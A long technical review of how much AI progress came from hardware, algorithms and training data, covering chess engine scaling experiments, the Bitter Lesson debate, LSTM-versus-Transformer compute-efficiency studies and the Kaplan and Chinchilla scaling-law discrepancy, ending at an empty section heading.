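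Speed alone doesn't explain Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997. It had lost to him in 1996 while searching 100 million positions a second, and doubling that speed added only about 60 rating points by the same rule. The team had also used advice from grandmasters to tune how the program scored positions. A six-game match is weak evidence of which player is stronger. AI Impacts notes that the win did not prove Deep Blue had the higher rating, and says the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006.

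In the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated how well a modern chess program would have played on the computers of Deep Blue's time. The test used Stockfish 8, a classical engine that searches ahead and scores positions without a neural network. Hippke had it play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and several older engines, and converted each slowdown into the speed of an old computer. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at 68 MIPS, and a desktop processor sold in 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS.

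A year later Hippke repeated the work with published data on how fast Stockfish runs on old PCs. In the new version, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC instead of a 1994 one. PC programs of the period did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware. Stockfish 8 needed to examine only about 100,000 positions a move to match Kasparov, and Deep Blue examined that many in under a millisecond. The comparison with human ratings is approximate because the program's ratings come from games between computers.

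The same measurements show that extra speed helps a program much less when it is already fast. Stockfish 8 lost 14 points when Hippke halved its search from 17.5 million positions a move, but 335 points when the starting figure was 8,500. A chess programmer with a very slow machine would gain a great deal from a faster one, while a programmer who already has a fast machine might do better to improve the software.

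These experiments still overstate the software's contribution, because Stockfish's programmers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games on modern machines. Programmers with only the PCs of 1997 could have tested far fewer changes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021). He divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. A program designed for a fast machine might have no advantage on a slow one. He therefore proposed two matches between an old program and a new one, with prizes for anyone who ran them well. In the first, played on old hardware, the new program gets less and less computing until the two are equal. In the second, played on modern hardware, the old program gets more and more until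 it catches up. Each match gives a ratio between the amounts of computing the two programs need to play equally well. The difference between the two ratios would show how much of the software's progress consisted of adapting to bigger machines.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first tested Rebel 6, one of the strong engines of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on modern hardware. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so Hippke could not measure how far behind it was. Hippke then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software accounts for about 62 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

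In Hippke's comparison, hardware accounts for 23 to 33 percent of the improvement, rather than the 30 to 50 percent Hippke reported. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from eight times the computing by the gap between the two programs, which was 379 or 631 points depending on the rating list. Both lists compare the programs on equivalent hardware, so the gap measures software alone and the 189 points should be added to it. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the balance may differ in longer ones.

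Hippke later graphed a longer period, comparing Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Christiano concluded from the graphs that modern software would have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware had therefore improved more when measured at the 1995 level of play, but software had improved more at the 2015 level, because Fritz could hardly reach that level on any machine.

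One commenter objected to the choice of chess, which has an unusually long record because progress was slow and steady. In other fields, a single paper has cut the computing needed by many orders of magnitude. In a similar 2020 test on Boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in logic, Fichte and colleagues ran twenty-year-old programs on new computers and new programs on twenty-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

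### Two studies across several fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared how much hardware and algorithms had contributed to progress in satisfiability, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. She usually estimated how much of a field's progress came from faster hardware and credited the rest to algorithms. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

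| Field | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, with large uncertainty |
| Go | About one rank a year for three decades | About half |
| Physics simulation | Various speed-ups | About half |
| Factoring | Record length grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose ten-thousandfold |

In chess, it is hard to separate the gains from better software from the gains from faster hardware. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to faster computers just as a new version of a program called Rybka took the lead, and the top rating jumped. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the new machines. Grace could tell that part of the jump in the top rating came from software only because other rating lists, which had kept their old hardware, also showed a jump.

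Grace also warned that people tend to report on algorithms because they have improved quickly. In satisfiability competitions, where all programs run on the same hardware, performance improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. One researcher had compiled a separate list of problems to illustrate progress. The time needed to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, but another remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year. Grace gave more weight to competitions, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

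Her findings on machine learning are now mainly a historical record. She reported steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in several areas, but faster recent progress on some vision tasks. AI Impacts later cautioned that machine learning had advanced more quickly since 2013.

Thompson and colleagues gave hardware a larger role. For each of five fields, they collected records of performance and computing power and fitted a line relating the two, with computing power on a logarithmic scale.

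| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | 18 to 22 for each forecast length | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

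In every field, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing power. This agrees with the scaling laws for language models, so improvement becomes expensive when prices no longer fall with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The percentages are much weaker evidence about the split between hardware and algorithms. Suppose that faster machines add 20 rating points to chess programs every year, new ideas add another 20, and computing power grows tenfold every five years. Ratings will then rise by exactly 200 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and computing will "explain" 100 percent of the variation, although it caused only half of it. The contribution of any other input that grows steadily alongside computing can be wrongly attributed to computing in the same way. Weather forecasters, for example, also acquired better satellites and more measurements.

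Thompson and colleagues defended their causal language by pointing to engineering experiments. For example, American forecasters can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether the result improves before they ask for money for a faster machine. Such tests establish that extra computing helps, but not how much of the past improvement it caused. In chess, the fitted slope of 242 points is close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers expected from speed alone. But a single slope hides how widely the gains vary. In Hippke's 2021 measurements, a tenfold increase in computing gained Stockfish 8 about 840 points at the slow end and about 70 at the fast end.

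Some of the samples are also small. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures on computing in only five. They had meant to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and they did not trust the figures for the third.

Go has the lowest percentage of the five, and its history suggests why. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many continuations, and the programs improved considerably. Neural networks brought a larger advance a decade later. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core when it considers just one continuation per move, and that older programs could not reach this level even on large clusters of computers. The better method is not the whole explanation,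 because KataGo's network learned from enormous numbers of games against itself, and that training would have been impractical on the older machines.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the trouble with chosen cases

In March 2019 Rich Sutton drew a general argument from histories like these in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it gets in the way, and search and learning, more general methods that can use far more computing, overtake it. His examples included chess, Go and computer vision, as *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) recounts.

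In the essay, Sutton advises researchers to work on algorithms that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. People often quote the essay as an argument for hardware over algorithms, but search and learning are themselves algorithms, and somebody had to invent good versions of them. SHRDLU's failure and the long rise of neural networks both fit Sutton's advice well.

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful programs still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. Image networks such as LeCun's work well partly because their designers made them look for the same feature everywhere in the picture. Brooks wrote that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computing if it had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and they use their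 own knowledge to label the examples.

Karpathy's rerun supports Brooks's view for small machines. When Karpathy replaced the 1989 design with a tiny version of a more general one, with about the same number of parameters and operations, the replacement recognized digits less accurately. But this does not refute Sutton, who expected built-in knowledge to help at first and to lose its advantage only as computing power grew.

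Brooks also thought that learning could not make up for some kinds of missing knowledge. He cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise the colour in any light. He added that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or more. He also pointed out that only large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019, that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He concluded that researchers should judge a method by the total human effort, machinery and energy it requires.

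Brooks and Sutton agree on more than their titles suggest. Brooks does not deny that learned programs beat hand-written ones at labelling images, and Sutton's argument leaves room for people who design better learning methods. They disagree about whether effort spent on building in knowledge is usually wasted. A list of famous cases can't settle that, because whoever compiles it already knows which methods won. Methods that failed even on large machines get less attention. One example is the Fifth Generation project, in which Japan's government spent about a decade from 1982 developing parallel computers for programs based on logic. It did not produce broadly capable AI.

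Neural networks disprove the rule that a method confined to small problems must be a bad one, and SHRDLU disproves Moravec's "with enough power anything will fly". These cases don't show how often a method that works on small problems goes on to solve larger ones as machines grow. Estimating that would require a list of promising methods drawn up before the outcomes were known, with a record of how much computing each later received. Even that list would leave out ideas that nobody pursued because they were poorly suited to the computers of the day. Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that computer architecture strongly influenced which models of thought AI researchers adopted.

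Even a very well-known case can be hard to classify. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an open question whether large language models were an instance of the bitter lesson. They use massive computing, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Either outcome could be cited as support for the lesson. If Sutton is right, language models will have been another method that relied too heavily on human knowledge. If they keep their lead, other people will count them among the greatest successes of general learning with large machines.

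## Training experiments that measure what better methods save

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of old and new methods than handwriting recognition or Go. Researchers can train one model with an old method and another with a new one on the same text, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this for methods that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023.

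The biggest change of those years was the move from long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, to Transformers. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed number of values, which have to represent everything that came before. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps the earlier tokens of a passage available and calculates how much each one matters for predicting the next token. During training it can process all the tokens in a passage at the same time, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

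### What single changes are worth

An ablation measures what one component of a working recipe contributes. The experimenter removes the component or restores its older version, then trains the model again. Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and trained it on ordinary web text. For each altered version, they tried at least three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the parameters), kept the best, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version reached.

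The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so a loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 200. If the version without some component needs 1.44 times as much compute to reach that loss, the component's compute-efficiency gain is 1.44.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
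| An optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of a plain one | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different formula for the artificial neurons | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| A different timetable for lowering the learning rate during training | Less than 1.05× |

None of these changes halved the compute on its own, and together they saved less than the separate figures suggest. To test the combination, the researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with the older versions of the neuron formula, the rescaling, the position encoding and the timetable. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate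 gains would give 21.7.

Almost all of the second shortfall comes from the first. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives about 6, and so does dividing 7.9 by 1.33, so the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer contributes about the same factor in both calculations. The shortfall arises mainly because the gains from the later components do not multiply.

An ablation puts an old part into a training recipe whose other parts researchers chose to work with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Some of the damage an ablation measures comes from this mismatch, and multiplying the results of several ablations can count the same mismatch more than once.

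The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many models of different sizes. In individual training runs, the four later changes together gave a gain of 2.7, not far below the predicted 3.55. The gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer was 5.9 in those runs, so multiplying the separate gains overstates the total for the whole sequence of changes on either measure.

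### Why a gain can grow with compute

The researchers next trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a scaling law to the best results of each family. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. To reach 4.4, at which the correct token typically gets a probability of about one in 80, it needed 29 times as much. (These figures come from the paper's revised version, and articles about the first version give slightly different ones.)

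The gain depends on the target because the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose that both methods have the same floor, and that above it the old method's loss is $A_1 C^{-a}$ and the new method's is $A_2 C^{-b}$. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one does as well with *C*/*f*, then

$$A_1 C^{-a} = A_2 \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b}$$

Solving for the gain *f* gives

$$f = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

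If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, without limit as long as both formulas hold.

In a hypothetical example, the old method has an exponent of 0.06 and the new one has 0.08. The gain then grows as compute to the power 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 0.25, so 10,000 times the compute makes it ten times larger. A new method that cut compute by a factor of three at 10^18 FLOP would cut it by a factor of 30 at 10^22.

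The *C* in this formula is the old method's compute. When that compute grows ten-thousandfold, the new method needs only a thousandfold increase to match its results. The gain therefore grows a little faster, as the cube root, when measured against the new method's compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The components added after 2017 made Transformers somewhat more efficient at every size but hardly changed the exponent. Switching the optimiser also made little difference to it. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers raised it more, so the Transformer's advantage was small at low compute but grew as compute increased.

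### How the total reaches 3,360

The researchers estimated progress up to 2023 by extending their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable models gives for that year. Their total is the product of three factors, so the table uses logarithms to divide the credit among them.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
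| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two gains are scale-dependent, and they account for 88 percent of the total in logarithms.

The second gain comes from correcting the rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule in 2020, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that it allowed too little text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the later rule was correct and calculated what developers would have lost by following the earlier one. They did not train any models to measure this, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many of the developers used.

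The third factor also relies partly on other people's work. It combines the 1.33 that the researchers measured with a published gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so it can have many more parameters without doing more calculation. An ordinary, or "dense", Transformer uses all its parameters for every token.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this factor should not be constant. It cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models at 10^22 FLOP, and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain increases with compute. If that is right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88 percent.

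By the same calculation, all the improvements in method together might save only a factor of 20 in compute at a fixed small budget of 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Hardware would then have improved more than methods for a developer with very little compute, whereas methods improved about a hundred times as much as hardware for a developer with a 2023 budget.

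This makes it hard to credit the 352-fold gain to algorithms or hardware alone. The gain required inventing the Transformer, but on these estimates most of its advantage over the LSTM would not have appeared if training budgets had stayed small.

Larger budgets may also make such inventions easier to find. In a thought experiment from Forethought, nobody has invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly overlook it, whereas an experimenter with a small machine might have attributed a modest gain to a poorly tuned LSTM. This applies only to ideas that somebody tries at a large enough scale.

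### The same models, two rates of progress

When a new method helps more at larger scales, increases in compute can look like a steady series of new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum essay whose writer disclaims any expertise in training language models, gives a hypothetical example. Developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 compute budgets, anyone who compares each year's models with an LSTM will find that algorithms improved tenfold over those seven years, or almost 40 percent a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm after the first year.

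Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own estimates. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of a dense Transformer.

The 63 percent roughly matches the derivation. If a gain grows as the cube root of the new method's compute, as in the invented example, a 4.1-fold increase in compute raises the gain by 60 percent.

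Both figures are correct. The first measures how quickly a developer who stayed with LSTMs would fall behind. The second kind of figure, which compares this year's method with last year's at the same budget, is the one that shows whether researchers are still finding better methods. A fast rate measured against an old method is no reason to expect next year's methods to be better than today's.

### How far the lines can be trusted

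The total of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions are about budgets at least 100,000 times larger. Gains might depend on scale differently at those larger budgets.

The LSTM results require even more extrapolation. The first two factors imply that an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude above the compute used for the largest LSTM in the experiment.

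Even the gap of 29 at the lower loss seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which comes to about 10^17 FLOP by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. An LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, according to the fitted formula.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the losses they had measured at 10^16 FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case, so this conclusion is much more secure than the estimate of 3,360.

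The exponents' margins of error, at most 0.001 either way, describe only how closely the points follow a line. They don't cover the possibility that somebody could have trained the LSTMs better. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each kind of network by testing eight values at each of eleven sizes, but they took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. One of these restricted the training signal to 32 tokens of text at a time, while the Transformer's passages were 128 tokens long.

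Dropout was another inherited setting that turned out to be a poor choice. The 2017 study recommended it, and AlexNet's designers had also used it. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's scaling law, getting that improvement from more compute alone would take about eight times as much, which matches the whole measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers at a loss of 5.3. The researchers noticed this and removed dropout from their experiments. They say that other settings might still narrow the gap or even change the exponent, and that it took researchers years to find the best way to scale up Transformers.

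*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning from much larger experiments. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, differences between architectures can almost vanish once every model is carefully tuned. The paper's standard 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia trained on the same data with the same budget. An experimenter who tuned only a new design and compared it with the weaker Transformer could have mistaken the 2.5-point gap for an architectural improvement.

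Some independent evidence supports the Transformer's steeper line. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models that also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, and their own exponent for Transformers lies within the range that another group measured on similar text. But other studies found that the choice of architecture hardly affected the exponent. Larger experiments with well-tuned LSTMs would help settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and Epoch AI reports, after speaking with the first author, that a shortage of compute kept them small.

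*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment written largely with an AI model, points out that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of more than forty innovations. A co-author of the paper replied that it covers only the years up to mid-2023, and that many of the innovations on the list came later. This is a fair answer about the historical total, but it means we can learn little from the experiment about how fast methods have improved since then.

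### Data as a third source of progress

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better training text. Even if they had varied the text, loss would have been a poor measure of its effect, because loss depends on which text a model has to predict. A model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts badly. Researchers usually have to compare data sets by testing the finished models, for example with a set of questions.

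The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data, compute and algorithms as separate drivers of progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data. He pointed out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, had almost the same architecture and training procedure as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performed far better. Qwen3 had learned from more text, and that text was much closer to the tasks used to test models and included large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code.

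Millidge's argument also suggests that some of the improvement may reflect preparation for tests rather than greater general ability. He compared the newer models to a child whose parents have prepared it obsessively for one exam. Such a child will do better than an unprepared child of equal ability, but its advantage will be smaller, or even reversed, in subjects the exam does not cover. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, he wrote, but nobody tests for that. He admitted that he was writing mainly from experience and had no detailed evidence.

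Comparing finished models seldom provides such evidence, because they differ in too many ways. The commenter who objected that the experiment tested too few innovations also observed that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and that no published algorithm obviously explained this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes in reply that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better-chosen settings could equally explain the result.

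The fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2 is just as hard to divide among its causes. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the model in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for training language models, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware more fully, and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but the author guessed them and did not run experiments to check them.

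Another reason Epoch AI thinks data matters is that models had improved over the previous year, although their training compute had not grown much. A scale-dependent method cannot explain this improvement, because its gain increases only when compute does.

### Old and new models on old and new data

Millidge proposed a direct test: training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, and J. Han published such an experiment. They chose one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and each included that year's architecture, optimiser and training settings. The oldest data set, OpenWebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest,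 UltraFineWeb, contained pages that a trained classifier had selected as useful from a much larger crawl of the web.

Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and data sets with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. All the models divided text into tokens in the same way. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. They then gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much compute an improved recipe or data set saved in reaching a given score.

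At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changing the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined improvement.

This division assumes that the gains multiply, but Patel and Han's other figures suggest that they don't. When they changed both the recipe and the data, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe multiplied, the total would be 44-fold. On these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only about 1.25-fold from the 2025 recipe, while one who already had the recipe would gain about fourfold from the data. Data contributes more in either order, but its share of the gain depends on which change comes first.

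Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They compared all 49 combinations of recipe and data set at one budget and found that a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each data set explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. The two findings are compatible, because effects on scores can add up even when savings in compute do not multiply. The comparison is noisy, since they trained each combination only once.

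The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, because their tests consisted of questions in ordinary English, and much of what a model learns from patents doesn't help answer them. Programming tests might have ranked the data sets differently. Patel and Han also warn that they tuned mainly the learning rate, so the gains from the model recipes are more uncertain than the margins of error indicate.

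### What changes at larger scale

Patel and Han think the main contribution of work on models may have been to make large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot detect. As networks and clusters of chips grow, memory can run out, the calculation can become too slow to be practical, and the adjustments to the parameters can become so large that training collapses. Many of the important changes to models dealt with these problems.

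Some problems rarely occur in small runs, so a technique that prevents them may appear to save nothing. Other savings don't show up in measures based on FLOP, which count only operations. FlashAttention reorganises the Transformer's central calculation so that chips spend less time moving numbers in and out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues mention it as an advance that saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Its benefit is therefore missing from a FLOP-based measure, even though developers pay for the time.

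The benefit of better data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest version kept about 2 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, often going over the same text many times.

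The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of all when compute was low, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models could learn something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. A model of 15 million parameters did not benefit from the shuffled documents, however long it trained.

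The gain from filtering therefore seems to shrink as compute grows, the opposite of the Transformer's. Both experiments tested only the selection of web pages, so this may not apply to other work on data, such as paying experts to write new examples.

The change may also be a long way off. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and used the results to predict how much compute it would take for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens to become more useful without one of the standard filters. They estimated about 10^30 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so compute budgets would have to grow roughly 10,000-fold.

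## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

Developers of language models face a version of the dispute over Lighthill's table-top worlds whenever they choose a training method. A full training run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, according to *No Second Run* (2026), an account of one such run, and most projects can afford only one. Developers therefore compare methods on small models and have to judge whether the best one will still be best at full size.

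### A rule that small models got wrong

Kaplan and colleagues based their 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text on small runs, with models of 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, state the rule as follows, where *N* is the best number of parameters, *D* the best number of training tokens and *C* the compute:

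$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

A developer who followed this rule with a thousand times the compute would make the model 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025).

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that both exponents should be about 0.5 (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). With a thousand times the compute, the model and the text should each grow about 32-fold. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, describes the team's three methods for estimating the exponents: training models of fixed sizes on different amounts of text, training different sizes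 with fixed amounts of compute, and fitting one formula for the loss to all the runs.

DeepMind then tested the rule with a large run. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and it needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

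Researchers later found several causes of Kaplan's error, all of which distorted small models more than large ones. One was the way his group counted parameters. They left out the embedding, a table of numbers that represents each possible token. This table is a small part of a large model but can be most of a tiny one. Pearce and Song fitted a formula in which a model with *N* other parameters has this many in total:

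$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

A model that grows from 1,000 parameters to a million by Kaplan's count becomes a thousand times larger, but the formula gives only about a twelvefold increase in its full size, from 476,000 to 5.7 million. Hoffmann's rule requires the text to grow in step with the full size, so it also grows twelvefold. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 12,000-fold by Kaplan's count. An experimenter would then conclude that a thousandfold increase in size goes with a 12,000-fold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of about 0.73. This calculation is rough, but Pearce and Song got similar results from a fuller simulation. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they counted as Kaplan's group had.

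*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that parameter counting was only part of the problem. Kaplan's group first measured an exponent of 0.88, then reduced it to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted. Porian and colleagues reproduced the original measurement on two collections of text and corrected one choice at a time.

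| Correction, each added to those above | Exponent for model size, first collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one other setting for each model size, with the learning rate no longer lowered | 0.52 | 0.50 |

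During the warm-up at the start of a run, the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Kaplan's group used a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. The smallest models should have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they needed extra text just to get through it, which made small models seem to need more text than they did. A fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because a small model trained on the ideal amount of text would have received only a few hundred adjustments. Correcting the way the learning rate fell during Kaplan's runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

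The quality of the fit did not reveal the error. On the first collection, a straight line through the logarithms explained 99.8 percent of the variation both when the exponent was wrong (0.86) and after it was corrected (0.52). Small models were still enough to find the right rule. Porian and colleagues trained models with at most 901 million parameters, and their runs used less than a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. Better-designed experiments of this size in 2020 could have kept developers from training several very large models on too little text.

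### Claimed speed-ups and fair comparisons

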